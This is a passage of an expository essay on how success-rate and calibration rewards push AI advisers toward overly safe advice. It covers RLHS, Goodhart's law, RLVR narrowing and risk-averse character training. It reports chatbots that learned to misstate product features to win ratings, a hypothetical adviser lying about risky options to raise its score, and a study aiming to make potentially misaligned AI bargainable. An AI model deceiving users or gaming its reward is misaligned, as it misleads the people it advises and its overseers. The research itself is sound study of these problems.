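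Their theory also connects this rule to the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose. Imagine asking the same question at every threshold from 0 to 1, with the usual penalty of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c should answer at every threshold below c and say "I don't know" at the rest. If a threshold of t has weight 2(1 − t), the total reward for a correct answer is

∫ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

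and for a wrong answer it is

−∫ 2t dt = −c²

with both integrals running from 0 to c. This is Othman and Sandholm's rule again. Stating a confidence is therefore like taking all of Kalai's tests at once, which explains why it teaches a model more than a single threshold does. When Damani and colleagues gave a model half a point for saying "I don't know", equivalent to one threshold at 50%, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, far above the 0.03 they got from the combined reward.

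Tan and colleagues use other weights to construct some rules that penalize overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, and some that do the opposite. In their experiments, the trained models tended to err in the direction the rule penalized less.

### What good calibration can hide

A model can be well calibrated and still be little help in deciding which answers to trust. If it is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence, its calibration error is zero. The user also needs the confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

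On this measure, the evidence for the combined reward is mixed. One standard test measures how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.50. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' reward raised the figure for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.50 to 0.69, but for Qwen3-8B only from 0.53 to 0.58. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the same reward and found no improvement, even though the calibration error fell. When they moved the trained model from one mathematics test to a much harder one, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

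Wang and colleagues think the cause is the model's behaviour before training. In three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers had a stated confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only outputs the model produces, so a model that almost never gives a confidence of 20% gets very little feedback on when 20% would be right. They added a preliminary stage that trains the model to state confidences across the whole range. For five training methods, this improved calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, while accuracy stayed similar. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the reward in another way, by using the confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer.

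These results suggest that the theory correctly describes the best policy but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. A reward can make honesty optimal and still produce a model that outputs "90%" too often.

### One right answer, or options of unequal value

Even a model that followed the best policy perfectly would be a poor adviser to the baker. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes that policy as giving the highest-probability answer with calibrated confidence. This is what a user wants when her question has one right answer. All wrong answers are worth about the same to her, so the answer most likely to be correct is also the most valuable.

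The baker's options differ in how much a success is worth, but the rule doesn't account for this. The table shows the adviser's expected reward for an honest forecast of each option and the option's expected value to the baker in thousands of dollars.

| Option | Chance of success | Expected value | Quadratic score | Othman and Sandholm's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95% | 9.5 | 0.905 | 0.9025 |
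| Middle | 60% | 22 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Bold | 30% | 31 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Village stall | 1% | −19.7 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

Othman and Sandholm's rule removes the incentive to recommend the stall. But squaring the chances of success doesn't change their order, so the adviser ranks the options exactly as under a success-rate reward. The preference for Safe is even stronger, because this rule rewards Safe ten times as much as Bold, compared with about three times under that reward.

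Asking for the probabilities of all the options doesn't solve the problem, because the adviser can gain by lying about the riskier ones. The baker knows what each option pays, so she could use the probabilities to choose the option with the highest expected value. If the adviser told the truth, she would choose Bold, and the adviser's expected score would be only 0.09. If the adviser instead said that Bold had a 10% chance of success and Middle a 25% chance, Bold would appear to lose $3,000 on average and Middle to earn $6,250. The baker would then choose Safe, which earns $9,500 on average, and the adviser's expected score would rise to 0.9025. The forecast for Safe is honest and would prove well calibrated over many clients, while the two false forecasts would go untested because the baker wouldn't choose those options.

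Othman and Sandholm prove that their rule works for a user who wants the option most likely to succeed, so their proof doesn't cover this case. The baker would want that option if she must earn $35,000 to keep her bakery and the evaluator counts only earning that much as a success. Otherwise she needs an adviser whose reward also depends on how much the option earns. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a reward that always favours recommending the best option can strictly reward honesty about that option's expected utility, but not about its chance of success.

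## Alternatives the evaluator never sees

The adviser could lie about the second shop because the baker never opened it. An honest but overly cautious adviser benefits for the same reason. If the baker opens the shop and it fails, she knows what she lost and who recommended it. If she signs the café contract instead, she learns what the contract earned but not what the shop would have earned. The shop's unknown result is a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened under an option nobody took.

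Waiting for the outcome before rating the advice doesn't fill this gap. Suppose the baker rates her adviser after a year and is entirely sincere. She gives 5 stars if she earned $40,000 or more, 4 if she earned $10,000, 3 if she broke even, 2 if she lost $5,000 and 1 if she lost $20,000. The adviser can then expect these ratings:

Safe: 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 3 = 3.95

Middle: 0.60 × 5 + 0.40 × 2 = 3.80

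Bold: 0.30 × 5 + 0.70 × 1 = 2.20

The five-star limit is partly to blame, but the baker also has nothing to compare her $10,000 with. If she had known the second shop was worth $31,000 on average, she might have given the café contract 2 stars.

Showing her the missing result would help only if she recorded how far apart the two results were. In 70% of cases, she would learn that the shop would have lost $20,000, and she would be grateful for the advice. In the other 30%, she would learn that she had missed out on at least $140,000. The differences between the two options average out to the $21,500 she gives up by following the safe advice. But if she only asks which option turned out better, she will conclude that the adviser was right 70% of the time.

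An evaluator with many clients could compare the results of different options if somebody tried each one. If every adviser in town recommends café contracts, nobody finds out how second shops do.

### How reputation makes advisers cautious

A more sophisticated evaluator than the baker in this example would allow for bad luck and consider only what a result reveals about the adviser's ability. Georgy Lukyanov, Anna Vlasova and Maria Ziskelevich show in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* that advisers can be too cautious even with such an evaluator.

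In the model, an investment officer examines a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. She sees private evidence about the project and recommends going ahead or doing nothing. The organisation carries out every project she recommends. More able officers see more informative evidence, but nobody knows which officers are able, including the officers themselves. The officer has a personal stake in the project's result and also cares about her reputation, which is the probability that outsiders assign to her being able.

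An officer who recommends doing nothing keeps the reputation she had, because able and weak officers do this equally often. If she recommends a project, a success raises her reputation and a failure lowers it. These two effects cancel out for the average recommendation, but not for a borderline one.

The numerical example in the paper shows why. Converted at $100,000 per unit, a good project earns the organisation $1 million and a bad one loses $1 million, so the officer should recommend any project with a better than even chance. Half of all officers are able, so her reputation starts at 50%. If officers follow the efficient rule, the projects they recommend succeed 62.5% of the time, and the model's formulas put an officer's reputation at 56% after a success and 40% after a failure. The expected reputation is then

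Average recommendation: 0.625 × 56% + 0.375 × 40% = 50%

Borderline recommendation: 0.5 × 56% + 0.5 × 40% = 48%

Outsiders judge a failure against all the projects that officers recommend, most of which looked more likely than not to succeed. The officer with a borderline project knows it is weaker than most, but outsiders can't see this, so she expects to lose two points of reputation by recommending it. If she does nothing, she loses no reputation, and the organisation doesn't see any loss because it has no record of projects she never proposed.

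Her personal stake has the opposite effect. In the example, she gains $40,000 from a success, loses $40,000 from a failure, and values two points of reputation at $2,000. She therefore recommends a project only when her expected gain from it covers the expected damage to her reputation, which requires about 52.5% confidence that it will succeed. Lukyanov and colleagues express this as a cutoff for the strength of her evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The efficient cutoff is 0.500 and hers is 0.550, so she recommends 45% of projects instead of 50%.

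The harm in this example is small because the projects she drops are only slightly better than break-even. Without them, the organisation loses about 1% of the total value it could have had. Lukyanov and colleagues present the numbers as a check on the theory, not as evidence about real organisations. The harm could be larger if the adviser had less of a stake in the result. An officer with no stake at all would prefer to do nothing when a project was borderline, wherever the cutoff lay.

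### Why paying after a failure is cheaper

An organisation that wants bolder advice might offer a bonus for each success. Lukyanov and colleagues show that a payment after each failure has the same effect and costs less. The two payments would have to be about the same size to persuade an officer with a borderline project, but her more confident colleagues would receive the success bonus more often than she would and the failure payment less often.

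The table uses a confidence cutoff of 50.8%, which is the best one for the organisation in the example. An officer at that cutoff needs an extra $1,391 on average before she will recommend the project.

| | Bonus after success | Payment after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Size of payment | $2,741 | $2,826 |
| Chance of paying it on a borderline project | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| Average gain to the officer with that project | $1,391 | $1,391 |
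| Chance of paying it on an average recommended project | 62.9% | 37.1% |
| Average cost per recommendation | $1,723 | $1,049 |

Most success bonuses go to officers with strong projects, who would have recommended them anyway. Borderline projects fail more often, so a payment after failure goes more often to the officers whose behaviour the organisation wants to change. In the example, this makes paying after failure about 39% cheaper than paying for success. The result holds even if officers don't dislike risk, as long as the average recommended project is more likely to succeed than the borderline one.

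In the example, paying for failure doesn't encourage the officer to recommend bad projects, because she still loses $40,000 when a project fails and gets back only $2,826. The model also assumes that she is always better off after a success than after doing nothing, even allowing for what outsiders might conclude about her. Without that condition, she might recommend projects because she expected them to fail.

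The organisation still shouldn't remove all the caution. Near the efficient cutoff, the extra projects are worth almost nothing, but persuading officers to propose them costs money. It therefore does best to lower the officer's cutoff only from 52.5% to 50.8%. If its rules limit payments after failure, it should pay as much as they allow and then add a success bonus to provide any remaining incentive.

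Instead of paying cash, an organisation could promise not to cut an officer's responsibilities after an approved project fails, or could judge her on whether the decision was reasonable when she made it. It could also review projects before launch and keep the results confidential. Outsiders who see that a reviewer has stopped a project think as badly of the officer as they would after a failure, but if they see only that no project went ahead, they can't tell whether she proposed one. In the example, no payment is needed if a confidential review catches about 5% of bad projects, or if a public one catches about 7%. A much stronger confidential review could make officers too bold.

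The cost comparison assumes the officer's base salary is fixed. If the organisation can cut her salary to recover what it expects to pay in bonuses, the two schemes may cost the same overall. The model also leaves out how hard she works to gather evidence, so it doesn't show whether protection against failure would make her careless.

The assumption that officers don't know their own ability matters most, because dropping it can reverse the result. Lukyanov and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Chen in which advisers do know, and career concerns can lead them to take too much risk. The numerical example shows one way this could happen. An able officer's confidence in a project can reach 90%, while a weak officer's never exceeds 60%. Suppose a project is worthwhile only if confidence is above 65%. Then only able officers should ever recommend one, so a recommendation is a sign of ability, and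 weak officers have a reason to make one too. Reputation therefore doesn't always favour safe advice. Its effect depends on whether evaluators see doing nothing as neutral or as a sign of low ability.

### When caution helps the people who hire the adviser

A company's managers also choose between projects that they understand better than their employers do. *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt* (Hirshleifer and Thakor, 1992) shows that managers who want to build a reputation favour relatively safe projects. The investment officer has the same bias, but here the company has borrowed money, and its lenders and shareholders want different things.

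Suppose the company owes its lenders $1 million. It can choose a safe project that returns $1.2 million for certain, or a gamble with even odds of returning $2.2 million or nothing. The gamble is worse overall because it returns only $1.1 million on average. But shareholders keep whatever is left after the company repays its debt, so they get $200,000 from the safe project and an average of $600,000 from the gamble. The lenders get all their money back from the safe project but only half of it, on average, from the gamble.

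A lender is much like an adviser rewarded for success rate, because the lender needs a project to return enough to repay the debt and gains nothing from further profit. A manager whose reputation depends on avoiding failure will therefore tend to choose the project that the lenders want, even though the shareholders hired her. Hirshleifer and Thakor argue that this can benefit the shareholders too. Lenders who expected her to choose a riskier project would charge more or refuse to lend, so a cautious manager allows the company to borrow more.

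The manager's caution benefits the company by ruling out bad gambles, but it also rules out good ones. If the gamble returned $4 million instead of $2.2 million when it succeeded, it would be worth $2 million on average, and the manager's preference for the safe project would cost the company $800,000.

An outsider who sees only that a company takes few risks can't tell whether its managers are protecting their reputations. Rasmusen (1992) reviews other explanations, including mistakes and simple rules that people follow because they can't analyse every choice. Another is that advisers who gain when their projects go ahead may overestimate them, and the people in charge respond by demanding caution. In that case, encouraging the advisers to be bolder would make the overestimation worse.

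### Training on simulated hindsight

A developer training an AI adviser can simulate the consequences of its advice, which an organisation with human advisers usually can't do. Liang and colleagues do this in Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), their remedy for ratings inflated by over-optimistic users. Their experiments also show how much an evaluator can learn from the outcome alone.

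The main experiment takes place in a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, at the lowest price. She has three to choose from, but she can't see their features or, in some cases, their prices. She asks a chatbot, then buys one of the products or leaves. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates the result, for example by revealing whether the television has 8K resolution. The customer judges the chatbot only after seeing this result.

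A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who visited two shops and chose the one with the better service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each of two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and used most of them to train those models as chatbots. For comparison, they trained other copies on judgments that the customer made before learning the outcome. To check the simulated customer, they asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the majority about which shop was better in all ten.

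The theory behind the method defines the utility of what happens after the conversation as

U = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the user does, θ stands for her preferences, and r is how good that moment is for her. The factor γ, a number below 1, gives later moments less weight. A hindsight rating reflects this sum over the steps the simulation covers, rather than the user's guess at it.

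The formula accounts for the size of a gain, but it adds up only what happened on the path the user took. In the first version of the work, Liang and colleagues define the hindsight value as the return the user has received so far. They also prove that comparisons based on a long enough simulation come close to those of an evaluator who sees the whole future. A longer simulation shows the evaluator more of what followed from the purchase, but nothing about the products the customer didn't buy.

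The method made the chatbots much more honest. In one example, the products were a television with 8K resolution for $1,860, another for $1,438, and a third for $1,010 whose resolution the chatbot didn't know. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the cheapest had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

The averages follow the same pattern. With one training method, immediate feedback taught Llama-2-7B to earn mostly 5-star ratings, but the customers' average utility was −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback instead raised their utility to 0.18. Utility still reached 0.12 when the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the outcomes, so the simulation didn't have to be very accurate to help.

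Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Half used the version trained on immediate feedback, and half used the version trained on hindsight. Each participant had a shopping requirement, could ask about the feature and the price, and received answers the chatbot had produced in advance. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

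| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. The hindsight-trained chatbot then kept its rating, and its users were far less likely to regret their purchases. It also did better outside shopping, averaging 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information, compared with 0.43 for the model trained on immediate feedback and 0.44 for the original. The version of the paper that Liang and colleagues published in July 2026 adds simulated restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

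### The products left in the shop

Participants in the study learned very little about their alternatives. Buyers found out whether their own product met the requirement, but not whether a cheaper one would have. Those who bought nothing received no new information, so someone whom the chatbot had talked out of buying a suitable television had no reason to lower their second rating. The rating of 3.71 therefore shows that people were fairly satisfied with what they got, but not how many could have done better.

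In one example from the appendices, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. A third cost $584, but the chatbot had no information on whether its racks were adjustable. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that they were. The one trained on hindsight avoided that error but told the customer that only the $950 model met her requirement. She bought it, paying $180 more than she needed to, and the advice would have seemed correct when she checked the racks.

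Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to "partial hindsight", the form of the method they used in the human study. With partial hindsight, the customer gets limited information about the outcome and none about the other products, so a chatbot can still gain by hiding or misstating prices. The researchers also tried "oracle hindsight", which gives the customer full information, including about the products she didn't buy. For Llama-2-7B, average utility was 0.18 with partial hindsight and 0.23 or 0.24 with oracle hindsight, depending on the training method. Most of the improvement over immediate feedback therefore came from seeing the outcome of the purchase, and seeing the alternatives added a little more.

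Unseen alternatives can matter more than that small difference suggests. In the shop, a customer who has the right feature can lose only by paying too much. The baker who signs the café contract gives up more than two-thirds of what she could have had on average, and her accounts don't record the loss.

### Hindsight when the options are risky

The shop experiment doesn't test whether hindsight training leads an adviser to prefer safe options, because its products differ in features and price, not in risk. The chatbot usually knows which television has the feature, so it can recommend the best product without risking a failure. The closest thing to a gamble is a cheap product with an unspecified feature, which would save the customer a few hundred dollars at most. Liang and colleagues leave differences in users' tolerance for risk to future work.

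Their way of collecting feedback suggests what might happen with riskier choices. They model an evaluator who compares two outcomes with utilities R and R′ and prefers the first with probability

σ(β × (R − R′)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The number β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better outcome. Suppose one adviser recommends the café contract, another recommends the second shop, and the evaluator sees one simulated result for each, with utility equal to the gain in thousands of dollars. If β is 0.1, the evaluator prefers the café contract in about 66% of comparisons. The shop fails 70% of the time, and when it succeeds, its huge gain still counts as only one win. Training that rewards the advice with more wins would therefore favour the safe option, even though the evaluator saw both outcomes and judged each pair sensibly.

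A less reliable evaluator would do slightly better. If β is 0.001, its choices are nearly random, but their small bias is roughly proportional to the difference in utility. The second shop's rare successes then outweigh its frequent failures, and the evaluator chooses the café contract in only 49.5% of comparisons.

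## What training does with a success-rate reward

Reinforcement learning is a kind of search. A model produces many responses, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is a success rate, more searching can make the advice worse while the score keeps improving.

A short calculation shows how. Suppose an adviser finds n options for a user and recommends the one most likely to succeed. Each option's chance of success, p, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A success pays 1 − p and a failure pays nothing, so long shots pay well and near-certainties pay almost nothing. The expected value of an option is

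p × (1 − p) = p − p²

The highest of the n chances is below x only if all n of them are, which has probability xⁿ. From this it follows that the highest chance averages n/(n + 1) and its square averages n/(n + 2). The recommended option is therefore worth, on average,

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 2) = n / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

| Options searched (n) | Average success rate | Average value of the recommended option | Average value of the best option |
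|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.167 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.076 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.250 |

A second option raises the success rate from 50% to 67% without adding value, and every further option lowers the value. With 100 options, the adviser succeeds 99% of the time, but the user gets only about 4% of the value she could have had.

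This result depends on payoffs falling quickly as success becomes more likely. If every success were worth 1, an option's value would equal its chance of success, p, and searching 100 options would raise the average value from 0.50 to 0.99. The search would still help if payoffs fell slowly. If a success were worth 1 − p/2, so that a near-certain success was worth about half as much as an unlikely one, the same search would raise the average value from 0.33 to 0.50.

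### What kind of Goodhart effect this is

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can break its connection to the goal. In the regressional form, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so selecting high scores also selects noise that happens to raise the score. In the extremal form, selection reaches cases unlike those where the measure used to work. In the causal form, somebody's intervention changes how the measure and the goal are related, as when a teacher alters test scores. In the adversarial form, a second party with goals of its own is involved.

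The search above is mainly a case of extremal Goodhart. An option's value is p − p², but a success rate measures only p. Subtracting p² reduces p by a tenth when p is 0.1 and by nine-tenths when p is 0.9, so both options are worth 0.09. An evaluator who had seen only options with low p would find that success was a good sign of value. Manheim and Garrabrant describe nearly the same mistake, in which someone fits a simple formula where the higher-order terms are small and then selects cases where they are large.

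The adviser's incentive also matters because a reward can lead an agent to undermine the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a "cobra effect", after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Breeding cobras changes the world, as would a counsellor's call to the admissions office, which this analysis rules out. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a "non-causal" cobra effect, in which the agent only selects among existing possibilities and that selection causes an extremal or regressional failure. This describes an adviser who picks the option most likely to succeed from a list, but not one who writes herself an easy target, because she is changing the measure itself.

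The classification affects the choice of remedy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the regressional form is the easiest to beat, because an evaluator can use Bayes' rule to allow for the noise in a high score. That wouldn't help here, because the adviser's 99% success rate isn't due to luck or measurement error and would hold if she advised another thousand people. The evaluator needs information about payoffs, which the success rate leaves out.

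### When optimisation stops helping and when it does damage

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies cases by what happens to the goal as selection on the measure becomes extreme. The goal stays below its maximum in the weak form, however hard anyone optimises the measure, and falls to its minimum in the strong form. The adviser's search can produce either form, depending on the payoffs.

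| Payoff from a success | Value as p approaches 1 | Highest possible value | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every option | 1 | 1 | No Goodhart effect |
| Random between 0 and 1, unrelated to p | 0.5 on average | 1 | Weak |
| 1 − p | 0 | 0.25 | Strong |

In the second row, the adviser ignores payoffs, and its recommendation has an average payoff. A better reward would help the user, but the search leaves her no worse off than a random recommendation would. In the third row, the search leaves her worse off than a random recommendation would.

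Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form, in which the measure becomes less and less informative but the goal still rises to its maximum. In their example, the measure equals the goal plus an error, both normally distributed, and the error varies less than the goal. If the goal and the error are independent and the goal has twice the error's variance, the goal rises by about two-thirds of a point for each extra point on the measure. But among the very highest scorers, the measure is almost no help in telling which has more of the goal.

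Earlier work put most of the weight on how common extreme errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found only a very weak effect for normally distributed errors, but a strong one when the errors had a thicker tail than the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In one of their examples, large errors tend to occur where the goal is small, and the expected goal shrinks in proportion to

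1 / m^(b − 1)

where m is the minimum score and a larger b means fewer extreme errors. With b = 3, doubling the minimum score cuts the goal to a quarter. Fewer extreme errors therefore make the goal fall faster, the opposite of what the earlier work would suggest.

In the adviser's search, the probability of success, p, never exceeds 1, so there are no extreme values. The damage comes entirely from the dependence between p and value, because the options most likely to succeed are also the least valuable. To judge whether a success rate is dangerous, an evaluator should therefore check how valuable the near-certain options are.

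### How a binary reward shifts a model's advice

The calculation assumes an adviser who deliberately picks the likeliest success. A language model can end up doing the same without choosing to. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a widely used training method called GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The method then calculates an "advantage" for each response:

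advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model answers the baker eight times, recommending the café contract in four responses and the second shop in the other four. A simulation then plays out each recommendation. All four contracts and one of the four shops succeed, roughly in line with their 95% and 30% chances of success. The average reward is 5/8, so each success has an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29. The advantages add up to about +3.1 for the contract responses and −3.1 for the shop responses.

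The model will now recommend the contract more often, even though the four contracts earned $40,000 in total and the four shop recommendations earned $90,000, after three $20,000 losses. If the reward had been the dollar amount, the same formula would have made the model recommend the shop more often.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a formula for how such updates add up. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on answers that a program can check.) Liu treats the model as a mixture of strategies. If strategy j starts with a share wⱼ and has an average success rate fⱼ, its share after an amount of training τ is proportional to

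wⱼ × e^(τ × fⱼ)

The formula is exact for an idealized version of the training, and GRPO stays close to it in Liu's simulations. The table shows the formula's results for a model that initially gives the baker good advice, recommending Bold 70% of the time. Values are in thousands of dollars.

| Training (τ) | Safe | Middle | Bold | Success rate | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 43% | 27.1 |
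| 2 | 26% | 25% | 49% | 54% | 23.2 |
| 5 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 77% | 15.8 |
| 10 | 93% | 6% | 1% | 92% | 10.4 |

Each unit of training nearly doubles the odds of recommending Safe rather than Bold, because e^(0.95 − 0.30) is about 1.9. The developer sees the success rate more than double, but the baker's expected gain falls by more than 60%.

The shift also becomes harder to reverse. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which training samples already common correct responses more often and so reinforces them more. By the last row of the table, only about 2% of groups of eight responses contain a successful recommendation of Bold. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses a simplified model to make a related point, that training on problems a model rarely solves can settle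 on a wrong approach before a correct answer appears.

None of these steps requires the model to intend to play safe, predict its reward, dislike failure or know that anyone is counting successes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves the term "adversarial Goodhart" for models that actively manipulate the measure, and describes the models in its own experiments as too weak to do that. A model can drift towards the café contract without that ability, so a developer who looks only for deliberate cheating could miss the problem.

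### Does this training narrow what a model can do?

Researchers disagree about whether training on a binary reward also reduces the range of problems a model can solve. They measure this range with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also counts problems the model solves only occasionally. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

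| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was much more reliable on a single attempt, but the original could solve more problems given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, and in programming and visual tasks. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, the original version of one model solved 23 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They conclude that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones.

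Chen and colleagues accept that pass@256 falls but dispute the conclusion. A problem that a model solves once in eight attempts has a pass@256 of almost 1, so further training on it can barely improve that score and may still reduce the variety of answers. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the original had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests.

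*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how practice on solvable problems could produce new abilities. A long solution fails if any step fails. If each of 20 steps has an 80% chance of being right, the whole solution succeeds about 1% of the time. If training raises that chance to 95%, the solution succeeds about 36% of the time.

Some of the reported narrowing may also be noise. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine publicly available trained models with the usual limits on response length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically significant switch from an early lead to a later deficit, and that result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. This is weak evidence that the others had no deficit, because the tests had little statistical power. For one model, Yang estimates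 that a test on 1,000 problems would detect the loss only about a fifth of the time.

A tight length limit can also hide untrained models' advantage, because they tend to ramble and the limit cuts off more of their answers. Yang therefore ran a cleaner test with a generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems. The table shows the trained model's lead over the original in percentage points.

| Trained model | Parameters | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts |
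|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The switch was statistically supported for the two smaller models but not for the larger ones. Hard problems became easier on average after training. The loss came from the 2–3% of problems on which a trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. The original version of ProRL solved each of two competition problems 14 times in 128 attempts. The trained version solved one 105 times and the other not at all.

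Liu argues that if each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, any shift that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on some problem. The model can avoid this loss if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, because it can switch to that strategy. The theorem doesn't establish which condition real models meet. Yang's results suggest that narrowing occurs in some models, but that it is small in the cases measured most carefully and is not inevitable.

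### What the narrowing dispute means for advice

Most users act on one recommendation, so pass@1 is closer to their situation, and a fall in pass@256 may not affect them. The fall matters more to a user who asks for several ideas and chooses among them. In the training example, a baker who asked the original model ten times would almost certainly hear about the second shop. After training to τ = 10, her chance of hearing about it would be about 9%.

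Liu's theorem also suggests how a habit of giving everyone the same advice could hurt a minority of users. Suppose 90 of 100 bakers want any gain they can get, and the other ten will lose their bakeries unless they earn $35,000. A model that recommends the café contract to everyone succeeds with 85.5% of the 100 bakers, compared with 60% if it recommends supermarkets to everyone. Training would favour the contract, and the ten bakers' chance of keeping their bakeries would fall from 60% to zero. A model that responds to each baker's situation can avoid this mistake. Liu proves that, under idealized training, no problem gets harder if the model learns a separate policy for each one.

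The preference for safe advice arises because the reward ignores the size of a success, so it would remain whether training narrowed or widened the model's range of ideas. The mathematics experiments are not evidence that models learn to give safe advice, since every correct answer is worth the same. Yue, Chen, Yang and their colleagues did not offer models options with different payoffs and reward them for each success. Nor did Liang and colleagues in their simulated shop. The drift in the baker's example is therefore a prediction from the reward and the training formula, not an experimental result.

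### Training a model's attitude to risk

Developers can also train caution directly. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did this in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, for a reason unrelated to advice. If an AI system had harmful goals but disliked risk, people might be able to pay it to cooperate, because it would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a small chance of seizing much more. The study therefore concerns the model's attitude to risk with its own resources.

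They aimed for constant absolute risk aversion, a standard form in which the utility of an amount x is

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

The degree of caution is set by α, which was 0.01 per dollar. At that level, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38, so the model should refuse the gamble if offered a certain $39 instead, but accept it over a certain $37. It should still take a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

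Dhoot and colleagues wrote short "constitutions" that describe a risk-averse character in the first person. One includes the line "I am risk-averse, not timid". They then had a model respond to 960 open-ended situations involving uncertainty, and trained it to respond more like a copy of itself that had the constitution in its instructions. They tried this on four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters.

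Training made the models choose the moderately cautious option more often, even though it never used the test's multiple-choice format. The effect was much larger in the two Gemma models than in the two Qwen models. When the format changed, for example by replacing probabilities with words such as "likely", the best Qwen versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the original format. On Gemma, training directly on that format worked as well or better.

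The degree of caution was harder to control. The largest Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right level. As a side effect, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, but their general knowledge barely changed.

One test comes closer to advice because the money belonged to a user. The Gemma models' trained caution with their own money carried over strongly to their own computing time, but more weakly to a user's money. Weak transfer may be good in an adviser. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the café contract would be worth only about $300 to the baker, because its 5% chance of earning nothing would outweigh almost everything else. She needs advice that fits her own savings and tolerance for loss, whereas the trained level of caution was chosen to make an AI system easier to bargain with.

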